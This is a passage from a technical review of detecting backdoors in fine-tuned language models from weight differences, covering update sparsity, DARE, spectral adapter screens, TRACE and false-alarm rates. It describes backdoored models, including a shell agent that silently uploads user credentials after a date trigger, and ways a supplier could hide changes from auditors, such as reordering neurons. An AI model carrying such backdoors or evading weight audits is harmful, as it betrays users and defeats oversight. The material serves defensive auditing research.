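The larger disagreement is about what causes the sparsity. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) repeated their RL training in fp32 instead of bf16 and got a model that performed identically, but whose weight changes were not sparse. Both results suggest that RL changes nearly every weight slightly and that rounding hides most of these changes.

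Two papers from 2026 support this explanation. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. They identify the learning rate as the main factor. At their rate of 0.000003, a weight near 0.02 must move in the same direction for about 20 steps before its bf16 value changes. Ten times that rate would cut this to about two steps, but RL becomes unstable at high rates. *SparseRL-Sync* reports that 99.3–99.4% of weights were unchanged per step in five RL settings, and that the sparsity appeared only when the trainer converted the weights to bf16.

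Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, who started the debate, have since moved closer to their critics. Their *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) attributes the sparsity to very small updates that rounding then suppresses. It also shows that the optimiser has a large effect. On Qwen3-8B, the usual AdamW changed about 9% of the weights, while plain gradient descent changed about 0.01% and reached almost the same average score on their reasoning tests (55.8 against 55.6). AdamW enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients, which probably pushes more of them past the rounding threshold. The gradient-descent updates were also more concentrated, with 99% of their energy in 26% of the possible directions, compared with 88% for AdamW. An auditor could therefore find very different sparsity and rank in two models that learned the same skill about equally well.

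It is still unclear whether the positions of the changed weights mean anything. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, they divided the number of positions changed by both runs in a pair by the number changed by at least one. This ratio was 0.55–0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37–0.47 expected for random positions. They conclude that the base model biases updates toward certain positions and that rounding only makes the pattern easier to see.

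Rounding could also produce some of this overlap. Every run starts with the same small weights, and those are the easiest to change in bf16. Zhu and colleagues found that the overlap fell to chance in layers they had rotated without altering the model's function, but a rotation also changes which weights are small, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The share of unchanged weights mostly reflects how the supplier trained the model. In the 2025 comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar data left about 7% unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share falls as RL continues. Many zeros in the weight difference therefore suggest a targeted edit only if clean reference fine-tunes with the same method, learning rate and length have far fewer.

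### Most changes can be redundant

Even a weight difference with no zeros may contain far more changes than the model needs. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2024) introduced DARE, which resets a random share of the changes to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. If it keeps a tenth of the changes, it multiplies each of them by ten. According to Rios and colleagues, DARE could drop up to 99% of the changes without much effect on performance.

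Keeping a random subset of the weight changes and scaling them up works when many small changes act together. Suppose 1,000 changed weights each add 0.01 to one of a layer's outputs, for a total of 10. Keeping a random tenth of the changes and multiplying them by ten leaves about 100 contributions of 0.1, so the total is still about 10, with a typical error of 1. If a single changed weight had contributed the whole 10, the total would be 0 nine times out of ten and 100 otherwise.

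DARE's success is therefore evidence that ordinary fine-tuning spreads its effect widely. Almost any random 1% of the weights is enough, so DARE doesn't identify an important 1%. DARE also shows that a mostly empty matrix can still have a dominant direction. If every entry of a 1000×1000 ΔW is 0.2, its only nonzero singular value is 200. After DARE drops 90% of the entries and rescales the rest, the top singular value is still about 200, and the random gaps add noise with a largest singular value of about 38.

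*DARE the Extreme* (Deng et al., 2024) traced the method's failures to very high drop rates, which require very large scaling factors, and to large weight changes from fine-tuning. In the example above, dropping 99% of the changes would raise the typical error from 1 to 3.

Rios and colleagues applied the same idea during training. They trained a small, randomly chosen share of the weights, froze nearly everything else, and got results competitive with LoRA on text classification. This result makes the subnetwork experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues less surprising, since a random subset of the same size might also have trained well. The choice of weights may still make some difference, as Nikdan and colleagues' experiment with robust PCA suggested.

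An auditor could use DARE as a rough test of how many weight changes a known behaviour depends on. The behaviour depends on many changes if it usually survives random dropping, and probably on only a few if it usually vanishes while ordinary skills remain. The auditor would first need a way to trigger the behaviour, and nobody appears to have tried this test on a backdoor.

### Weights that matter more than others

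Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the parts of Llama 2 chat models that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. They isolated about 3% of the individual weights and, in a separate analysis, about 2.5% of the ranks. Removing either set badly weakened refusals but left most general ability intact.

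These shares are small, but 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million weights, too many to inspect one by one. The result also describes the finished model's weights, and a fine-tune can weaken refusals without changing the safety-critical ones. When Wei and colleagues froze those weights, fine-tuning on harmful examples still removed the safety behaviour, so an auditor who checked only those weights could miss the damage.

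The region may not be specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues reported in 2025 that the weight directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened unsafe behaviour, and they found no subspace that controlled safety alone. They defined their regions differently from the earlier study, so their results don't refute the removal experiment, but they do make it risky to interpret a change in a supposed safety region as a change to safety.

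Liu, Pang and colleagues found another small set of influential weights in *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025). They replaced each base matrix W with a low-rank approximation and selected the 5% of positions with the largest entries in that approximation. Adding weak random noise to these "principal weights" in LLaMA-2-7B reduced the model's accuracy on arithmetic problems to zero. The same noise had little effect on weights chosen in other ways, including by their size in W.

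Training only the principal weights also worked well. LLaMA-3-8B trained this way averaged 81.8% on a set of arithmetic tests, compared with 80.2% for full fine-tuning and 79.4% for LoRA. But the best weights to train depend on the training method. Zhu and colleagues found that RL tends to update weights other than the principal ones, and that training only the principal weights with RL gave the worst learning of all the subsets they tried.

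For an auditor, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, because a small change to a principal weight may matter more than a large one elsewhere. Low-rank structure can also produce large entries. Liu and colleagues worked with W, but the same arithmetic applies to ΔW. Suppose a rank-one change has strength 10, and its output direction has 0.6 in one coordinate and its input direction 0.5 in another. The entry where they meet is 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3, whereas if both directions were spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates, every entry would be 0.01. A list of the largest entries would put the 3 near the top, although it belongs entirely to the low-rank part, L.

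It therefore helps to make the list twice, once from ΔW and once after subtracting the strongest directions. An entry that disappears from the second list was part of a direction. A rewritten neuron can disappear too, because a change to a single column is both sparse and low-rank, so the auditor should keep both lists.

### Choosing a measure

The best test for an outlier depends on the outlier's shape. The table below starts with a 1000×1000 matrix of random noise with variance 1 and adds one change at a time. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the entries divided by the square of their average square. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and rises when a few entries are extreme.

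| Change added to the noise | Largest entry | Longest column | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 34 | 3.00 |
| One weight changed by 8 | 8 | 34 | 3.00 |
| One weight changed by 30 | 30 | 44 | 3.81 |
| Every entry in one column changed by 3 | 6 | 100 | 3.08 |
| Every entry in the matrix changed by 0.2 | 5 | 35 | 3.00 |

The column length clearly shows the rewritten neuron, while the largest entry barely changes. The change of 8 to a single weight appears only in the list of largest entries. Kurtosis averages over a million entries, so it changes substantially only with the change of 30. None of the three measures reveals the change of 0.2 to every entry, although the same added direction cut the stable rank tenfold in an earlier example.

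Some neurons change a lot in every fine-tune, so an auditor can score each neuron by how many standard deviations its column's length is above that column's mean length in clean reference fine-tunes. Khilar scores tokens the same way.

For example, suppose neuron A has column lengths of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 in six clean fine-tunes and 0.95 in the suspect. The clean lengths have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so A scores 0.7. Neuron B has lengths of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 in the clean fine-tunes and 0.40 in the suspect. Its clean lengths have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.014, so B scores 21. Sorting by raw length would rank A above B, even though B's length in the suspect is far more unusual.

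A score of 21 could occur by chance, because six references give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, and a large model has many neurons for which that estimate could be far too small. Llama 2 7B has about 352,000 MLP neurons. If the lengths followed a bell curve and the neurons were independent, about one ordinary neuron would score above 22 by chance. With 22 references, about one would score above 6.

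The auditor can guard against this as Khilar did, by rescaling all the differences to the same overall size and then checking how high the clean fine-tunes score.

Bulut's one-page summary compares tokens instead of lengths. It lists tokens for the strongest directions and the most changed neurons, and ranks a token lower if it also appears for many clean fine-tunes. On the page for one model with the ".invalid" backdoor, "invalid" was among the ten best matches for 20 directions and for none of the 30 references. The 20 included both singular directions and single neurons, which suggests that a trained backdoor can leave traces in both.

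### Shifted token rows

In the embedding table, the auditor can score token rows instead of neuron columns. Khilar describes an older defence, E-PUR, that measures how far fine-tuning moved each word's embedding in BERT, an early language model, and divides that distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency. Common words get more updates, so a shift of the same size is more suspicious in a rare word. A word that appears 100 times scores three times as high as one that moved equally far but appears a million times. The trigger words scored 0.4353, compared with less than 0.1 for ordinary words. E-PUR then reset the outlying rows. Its developers presented it together with a method called Fine-mixing.

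The measure works best on rare triggers. If a model has separate input and output embeddings, a token that never occurs in the fine-tuning data receives no gradient in the input table, so its row doesn't change except through any weight decay the optimiser applies. A rare token whose row changed in any other way must have appeared in the fine-tuning data, but it may not be a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed the same with harmless controls for words that the reader matrices had learned.

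Some attacks change only the embedding rows of the trigger's tokens. Khilar cites one, TrojFM, that succeeds on 93.5–98.3% of triggered inputs. An auditor who subtracted the base model's weights would find nonzero differences only in those rows, and so would identify the trigger immediately.

But the signal disappears if the supplier freezes the embedding table. Khilar and Bulut both froze it in their full fine-tunes, and their backdoors still worked. Many LoRA adapters also leave the table unchanged. An unchanged table is therefore no evidence that a model is clean.

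### Audits of models with edited neurons

The most direct evidence on neurons comes from a study by Zeng and colleagues that Bulut describes. Two frontier language models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, examined, one at a time, 114 checkpoints with a backdoor planted by editing a few neurons and 103 unedited public models. The edited checkpoints were variants of three base models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

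| Auditor | Edited checkpoints flagged | Unedited checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% of 114 | 2 of 103 |

Both models found more than half of the edited checkpoints and raised few false alarms. But GPT-6 Astra flagged one unedited checkpoint and gave no verdict on the other 102, so it cleared none. A flag from this auditor would be strong grounds for a closer look, but the lack of one would not show that a checkpoint is unedited.

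The auditors could also run the checkpoints, so these rates don't measure how much they could learn from the weights alone. In Bulut's pilot, the auditor had only the weights and flagged 2 of 17 backdoored fine-tunes and none of 21 clean ones. Edited neurons may be easier to find than a backdoor from ordinary training, since the auditor can compare them with the rest of the matrix. The two studies also differed in model size, type of backdoor and access, and any of these could explain the difference in detection rates. A fairer test would give the same auditor both kinds of backdoor in the same base model, first with the weights alone and then with permission to run the model.

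## Screening many fine-tunes with spectral statistics

Reading tokens, inspecting neurons and testing candidate triggers all take time for each suspect model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) notes that public sites host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, so a site that wanted to check them all would need a much faster method. One option is to reduce each ΔW to a few numbers, such as its largest singular value, and learn which values are typical of backdoored fine-tunes. This screen can't identify the trigger or the payload, but it could pick out the adapters that deserve a full audit.

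### Finding poisoned examples in a training set

The idea comes from a method for cleaning training data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, studied image classifiers whose training sets contained some mislabelled images with a small mark, such as a plane with one altered pixel and the label "bird". A network trained on them learns to classify other marked planes as birds. The defence has five steps:

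1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For every image with a given label, record the activations in one of the network's later layers, and subtract the average for that label.
3. Stack the resulting vectors into a matrix and compute its strongest singular direction, v.
4. Score each image by the square of its vector's dot product with v.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the attacker is assumed to have added. After doing this for every label, retrain the network from scratch.

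Suppose a fraction ε of the images with one label are poisoned, and Δ is the difference between the average clean vector and the average poisoned one. If both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ, the covariance of the mixture is

Σ + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The second term has rank one, so the poisoned images add a single direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups if

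‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Separation here means that some cutoff has less than a fraction ε of the clean images above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned images below it.

For example, suppose 5% of the images are poisoned and both groups have variance 1 in every direction. The condition then requires a gap of at least √120, or about 11. With a gap of 11, the variance along v is about 6.7, compared with 1 in every other direction. The average score is about 1.3 for clean images and 110 for poisoned ones. If only 1% of the images are poisoned, the required gap rises to about 24.5. The condition is a worst-case guarantee, so the method can also work with smaller gaps.

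The method worked well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. In eight attacks that added 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, one round of removal left between 0 and 7 of them. With 250 poisoned images, it left between 0 and 57. The two worst results came from the two weakest backdoors, so methods that rely on a strong signal from the backdoor may work less well when the backdoor is weak. Applying the same steps to the raw pixels failed because the mark stands out only after the network has learned to respond to it.

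Other attacks produce a smaller gap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images with no visible trigger and tests the defence on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. For most pairs of classes, the defence found none of the poisoned images, even though it was allowed to flag 135 images.

SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, addresses a different weakness, which is that the strongest direction in the data may be a harmless one along which clean images vary a lot. Suppose clean images have variance 9 in one direction and 1 in all the others. Suppose also that 5% of the images are poisoned, and that their mean differs from the clean mean by 6 along one of the variance-1 directions. The poison raises the variance there to only 2.7, so v points along the harmless direction. SPECTRE estimates the covariance of the clean images and rescales the data so that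 clean images vary equally in every direction. The poisoned direction then has variance 2.7, while the others have variance 1. The estimate has to be robust to outliers, because an ordinary covariance would include the poisoned images, and rescaling with it would reduce the variance along the poisoned direction to 1 as well.

SPECTRE doesn't always work either. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on attacks against a technique that compresses a training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated clean from poisoned images of house numbers, but not images from CIFAR-10. Researchers still apply the original method to newer kinds of model, such as models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).

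An auditor who has only the weights can't use either method, since both need the poisoned training examples and the activations they produce. The theorem is also about a small group of examples among many clean ones. It doesn't imply that a backdoored weight difference will have an unusually strong direction, and that claim needs separate evidence.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) looked for such evidence in LoRA adapters that change the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention layer. It computes five statistics for each matrix. The table gives their values for two rank-4 examples, one with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 and the other with 2, 2, 2 and 2. The kurtosis values assume that the coordinates of the singular directions are normally distributed.

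| Statistic | Definition | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 4 | 2 |
| Overall size | √(Σσᵢ²) | 4.7 | 4 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Entropy | −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ, where πᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 1.21 | 1.39 |
| Kurtosis | average fourth power of the entries, divided by the square of their average square (after centring) | 6.4 | 4.5 |

Computing five statistics for each of four matrices gives 20 numbers per adapter. The first four statistics take little compute, because a 16×16 matrix computed from the two LoRA factors has the same nonzero singular values as the full ΔW. The fifth, kurtosis, requires the full matrix. A logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the 20 standardised numbers and converts it into a score between 0 and 1.

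Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated the detector for each base model on 400 benign adapters and 100 poisoned ones. The benign adapters came from eight datasets covering instructions, reasoning, question answering, code and classification. Half the poisoned adapters responded to the rare token "cf" and half to the phrase "Important update:". Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of their training data. The detector made no mistakes on 50 new benign and 50 new poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B or Gemma-2-2B.

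The new adapters used the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates, and their benign datasets had all appeared in the calibration set. The result therefore shows that the detector can detect further examples of a known attack. An auditor would also want to know how it performs on a new trigger or payload.

The detector can recognise backdoors whose payload is hard to read. On Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues decoded the strongest direction of the output matrix into tokens and looked for forms of "HACK" among the top 20, counting a missing token as rank 21. The average rank was 21.0 for benign adapters, 20.4 at 1% poisoning, 9.6 at 3% and 4.8 at 5%. At 1%, the payload was therefore usually missing from the top 20, but the detector still classified every test adapter correctly.

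### Concentrated directions and large entries

The table below shows how well each statistic alone separates the calibration adapters. The values are AUROCs averaged over the four matrices, and a statistic can score high whether poisoning raises or lowers it.

| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Overall size | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
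| Concentration | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| Kurtosis | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

The detector uses evidence of both the low-rank part L and the sparse part S that a decomposition would separate. Concentration and entropy measure how unevenly the weight difference's strength is spread over directions, which is a property of L. Kurtosis is sensitive to a few extreme entries, like those in S. Both kinds of statistic carry some signal for every base model, and kurtosis is by far the best single statistic for Llama.

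However, a high kurtosis doesn't prove that an adapter has a separate sparse part, because directions with a few large coordinates also produce large entries. Concentration alone can raise the kurtosis too. If the directions have bell-curve coordinates, the kurtosis of a large low-rank matrix is about

3 + 6 / (participation ratio).

Even if no coordinate were unusual, an adapter with 16 equally strong directions would have a kurtosis of about 3.4, and one with a single direction would have 9. On Qwen, where kurtosis and concentration did equally well, they may largely measure the same thing. On Llama, kurtosis did much better than concentration or entropy, so the coordinates of the directions probably matter there too. Recomputing the kurtosis after removing the strongest direction would help distinguish the two effects.

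Which statistics are useful also depends on the matrix. The trained detector gave the most weight to the value matrix for Qwen and to the query and value matrices for Gemma, but it spread the weight over the query, output and key matrices for Llama. In a comparison of 2,104 adapters, the base model affected the statistics more than poisoning did. A site would therefore need a new set of benign and poisoned adapters for every base model it supports.

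### A statistic that failed on a larger model

Lelle tested a simpler screen on adapters that detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. A backdoored adapter labels an injection "BENIGN" if the prompt begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". On Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the backdoor work every time.

The adapters change all seven attention and MLP matrices in each of 28 layers, or 196 matrices in total. Lelle divides the size of each matrix's ΔW by the square root of its number of entries, then takes the standard deviation of the 196 results. This takes less than a second on an ordinary processor. The table gives the ranges in units of 0.00001.

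| Base model and LoRA rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 7.75–8.13 (3 adapters) | 8.29–8.55 (3) | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 10.24–10.52 (4) | 10.62–11.19 (30) | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 12.55–12.81 (3) | 13.04–13.43 (3) | 1.00 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 5.78–6.32 (4) | 5.73–6.42 (19) | 0.645 |

On the smaller model, poisoned and clean adapters separate perfectly at each rank, but no single threshold works for all three ranks. A threshold set at rank 16 would miss every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32. An adapter's configuration file normally gives its rank, so a screener can use a separate threshold for each rank.

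The failure at 7B is more serious. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70, and the best one caught only 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones. Poisoning shifted the average by only 0.26 times the standard deviation of the clean adapters, compared with about 4.2 times at 1.5B. The random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the examples, had a larger effect than the poison.

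The backdoor was easier to install in the larger model. With 15 poisoned examples, it succeeded on 96% of triggered prompts at 7B and 31% at 1.5B. A stronger backdoor therefore doesn't have to leave a more visible change in the weights.

Two model sizes and one trigger can't establish a general trend, and model size isn't the only thing that matters. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same statistic also failed, with an AUROC of 0.556, while the average size of the changes separated the adapters perfectly. That comparison had only three clean and three poisoned adapters, and a useless statistic would perfectly separate groups that small one time in ten, counting either direction. Some of the 19 candidate statistics could therefore easily succeed by luck.

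Lelle also found that measures of singular-value concentration were near chance, even at 1.5B, which conflicts with Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' results. Their attack taught the adapter to write a new word, whereas the attack Lelle tested made it give an answer it already used for harmless prompts. The results may differ because a new output needs its own strong direction, while redirecting inputs to an existing answer does not. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by training both attacks on the same base model.

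The location of the backdoor may also matter. In one of the poisoned adapters, Lelle replaced the outputs of some matrices with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the MLP down projections in four middle-to-late layers reduced attack success from 73% to 3%, while replacing those of the value projections never reduced it below 47%. A screen that covers only attention matrices could miss a backdoor like this if the adapter also changed the MLP.

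The results agree with the findings of TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoored models. Khilar cites its final report, which found that reading the weights works best for small models when the auditor has reference models for comparison, and works much worse for large, complex models.

### Comparing a change with known kinds of fine-tuning

A more basic limitation is that all five statistics have the same values for ΔW and −ΔW, even though one could make a model refuse harmful requests and the other could make it comply. Similarly, in Altaf's experiment with swapped preferences, training on real and random preferences produced nearly the same stable rank. To distinguish such changes, a screen has to use their directions, including the signs.

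TRACE, the method that Bao and colleagues developed, does this with reference fine-tunes of known purpose. Some references learn to comply with harmful requests, some learn to refuse them, and others learn ordinary tasks. The method averages the weight differences of the harmful references to get C. It then averages the other two kinds, giving each equal weight, to get N. For a suspect model, it finds the nonnegative numbers a and b that make aC + bN as close as possible to ΔW. The score is

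a / (a + b).

For example, suppose each weight difference is a vector of two numbers, with C = (2, 1), N = (1, 2) and ΔW = (4, 5). The best fit is exact, with a = 1 and b = 2, so the score is 1/3. Doubling ΔW would double both a and b and leave the score unchanged. The score therefore depends on how closely the change resembles each kind of reference, not on the size of the change.

Bao and colleagues tested this on four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also tested the overall size of ΔW, the strongest directions, a version of the five spectral statistics, and PEFTGuard, a neural network trained to classify adapters directly from their weights. The table gives AUROCs for separating fine-tunes that learned to comply with harmful requests from those that didn't.

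| Method | Same data sources | Same prompts, but refusals as answers | Different harmful dataset | Newly written data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall size | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Five spectral statistics | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Strongest directions | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| PEFTGuard | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The second column is the most informative, because both groups of models were trained on the same harmful prompts and differed only in the answers they learned. TRACE separated them almost perfectly. PEFTGuard's AUROC of 0.15 means it usually gave the refusing model the higher score. Bao and colleagues had to adapt both PEFTGuard and the spectral statistics to their query-and-value adapters, so the results for these two may understate how well the original methods work.

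TRACE also worked when harmful examples were a small part of the training data. Its AUROC for separating these fine-tunes from ones with no harmful examples was 0.72 when harmful examples made up 1% of the data, 0.84 at 2% and 0.995 at 5%. The overall size of ΔW reached only 0.61 at 5%. On two models trained on 10,000 varied instruction examples, the TRACE score still rose steadily with the share of harmful ones. This is encouraging, since several methods for reading the content of a fine-tune do worse on varied data. Four to eight references of each kind gave nearly the same scores as the full set of 16.

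LoRA references could also rank full fine-tunes by their share of harmful examples, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. But in three of the four base models, the harmful directions from LoRA and full fine-tuning were almost at right angles, with cosines below 0.01. The ranking apparently relies on a small shared component, so an auditor would be wise to use references trained the same way as the suspect model.

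These tests used models that comply with harmful requests in general. For backdoors that produce toxic answers after the trigger "SolidGoldMagikarp", the original TRACE score had an AUROC of 0.23, so it usually ranked clean models above backdoored ones. When Bao and colleagues added 24 reference fine-tunes with the same backdoor for each base model, the average AUROC rose to 0.72, with results ranging from 0.56 on OLMo to 0.99 on Qwen. With only eight backdoored references, the average was about 0.35. A version of PEFTGuard trained for backdoors reached 0.57.

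Comparison with references can therefore detect kinds of change found in the references, but may mislead about other kinds. In the backdoor test, the auditor had to know the attack in advance and still got mediocre results on most base models.

### Comparing with a benign fine-tune of the same recipe

A site could instead train its own benign version of each suspect model and compare how far each model's weights moved from the base. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tried this on agents that run shell commands. Once the system date reaches 2026, the backdoored agents add a command that uploads the user's credentials, and their replies never mention it. The researchers trained a benign agent with the same recipe on the same conversations, but without the poisoned copies.

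The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the change in each matrix as the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of its weights before and after fine-tuning. A value of 0.0067 means that the share of weights below some cutoff differs by 0.67 percentage points between the fine-tuned and base versions. Each model's score is the largest value over all its matrices.

| Base model | Benign agent | Backdoored agent | Ratio |
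|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The backdoored agent moved further in both cases, even when Pallakonda and colleagues compared checkpoints after the same number of training steps. But the benign 8B agent moved about four times as far as the backdoored 4B agent, so the raw score can't be interpreted without a matched benign model.

The test used one benign agent per size, so it can't show how much the score varies between training runs. Lelle's results suggest that this variation could be as large as the effect of the poison. The poisoned examples also taught the agent an extra behaviour, and learning a harmless one, such as writing a log entry from 2026 onwards, might have moved the weights just as far. A control agent trained on that harmless behaviour would help to distinguish the effect of the poison from the effect of learning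 any extra behaviour.

The comparison is also hard to make in practice. Pallakonda and colleagues knew the recipe and had the clean half of the training data. They point out that a supplier can misstate the recipe, and they did not test how closely the benign model has to match. The statistic ignores where each weight is, so shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy the model but leave the score at zero.

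### When backdoors are rare

Even an accurate screen can produce mostly false alarms when few adapters are poisoned. Suppose a site checks 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are poisoned, and the screen flags every poisoned adapter and 2% of the clean ones. It flags 1,998 clean adapters along with the 100 poisoned ones, so a flagged adapter has less than a 5% chance of being poisoned.

In general, if a fraction p of adapters are poisoned and the screen flags a fraction d of those and a fraction f of the clean ones, the number of false alarms per true detection is

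f(1 − p) / (dp).

An AUROC doesn't give d and f directly, because both depend on the threshold. The next table sets f to 2% and assumes that the scores of clean and poisoned adapters follow bell curves of the same width. The real distributions may differ, so the table gives only rough estimates.

| AUROC | Example | Poisoned adapters found | False alarms per true detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Twenty-number detector | 100% | 20 |
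| 0.979 | Kurtosis alone on Llama | 79% | 25 |
| 0.721 | TRACE with backdoored references | 11% | 180 |
| 0.645 | Lelle's statistic at 7B | 6% | 320 |

The true share of poisoned adapters on public sites is unknown, and one in 1,000 is only an illustration. If the share were one in 100, there would be a tenth as many false alarms per true detection. The same calculation applies to slower methods, such as the language model that read Bulut's one-page summaries, which at one in 1,000 would raise about 26 false alarms for each true detection.

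A perfect test result doesn't remove the problem, because small tests can't measure low false-alarm rates. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found no false alarms among 50 benign adapters per base model, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 5.8% would still get that result one time in twenty. That rate would mean about 58 false alarms for each poisoned adapter. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a site would have to test about 3,000 benign adapters with no false alarms.

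A site can still use a weak screen to decide what to audit first. If a second test also catches every poisoned adapter and flags 2% of clean ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's, only about 40 of the 1,998 false alarms remain alongside the 100 true detections. But tests based on the same weight difference often have correlated errors. Khilar's two false alarms came from clean models trained at an unusually low learning rate, and a second statistic that also depends on the size of ΔW could well flag the same models. A test that runs the suspect model in isolation would probably be a better second stage.

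## Changes that escape a reading of the weights

A checkpoint can pass every test described so far and still contain a backdoor. The supplier may have expressed the same model with different weights, or trained it to pass the auditor's test. Some changes may also be too hard for any practical algorithm to find, even though the weights contain enough information to reveal them.

### The same model in a different order

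An MLP adds up the contributions of its neurons, so reordering the neurons in the fine-tuned model's file doesn't change the output, but it greatly changes the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, whose columns in the base model's writer matrix are (3, 1) and (1, 2). Each neuron adds its column, multiplied by its activity, to the residual stream. Fine-tuning changes A's column to (3, 1.1) and leaves B's alone. A supplier could then list B first and reorder the reader matrices to match. If A has activity 2 and B has activity 1, the layer outputs (7, 4.2) in either order, but the reordering changes the columns of the weight difference from (0, 0.1) and (0, 0) to (−2, 1) and (2, −0.9).

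| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Fine-tuned, same order | (3, 1.1) | (1, 2) |
| ΔW, same order | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0) |
| Fine-tuned, B first | (1, 2) | (3, 1.1) |
| ΔW, B first | (−2, 1) | (2, −0.9) |

With B first, ΔW is about 31 times as large and has no zeros. The real change appears only as the difference between 1 and 0.9. If a supplier reorders thousands of neurons, ΔW looks like noise about 1.4 times as large as the weights, and a reader can learn almost nothing about the fine-tuning from its strongest directions and longest columns.

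Petrowitsch and colleagues have a model that mentions whales after a trigger string. They reordered and rescaled its hidden units without changing what the model computes. The highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st in the J++-lens readout of ΔW, and from 28th to 2,032nd in the logit-lens readout.

The cosine check for the right base model would expose the reordering, because the score would fall to nearly 0. An honest supplier has little reason to shuffle neurons, so an auditor should be suspicious if the MLP matrices score near 0 while the embedding table still matches the base.

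The auditor can also try to undo it by aligning the neurons before subtracting. They compare the reader rows and writer column of each neuron in the suspect model with those of the base neurons, then pair the neurons one to one to maximize total similarity. In the example, the column (1, 2) has a cosine of 1 with B and 0.71 with A, so it clearly matches B.

Matching should be easier in a real model because unrelated vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly at right angles. In a layer with 4,096 residual-stream coordinates and 11,008 neurons, the best wrong match would have a cosine of about 0.07 if the neurons were unrelated, while a lightly fine-tuned neuron should have a cosine close to 1 with its original. The cosine ignores length, so it also works on rescaled neurons. For attention, the auditor can compare matrix products that stay the same however the supplier factors them.

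Alignment could fail for neurons that training changed heavily. It could also confuse two nearly identical neurons, though that mistake would add little to ΔW. The comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues doesn't include an alignment step, so it doesn't show how much of the readout alignment would restore. If the neurons were only reordered after light fine-tuning, alignment should restore nearly all of the readout.

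### An attacker who knows the test

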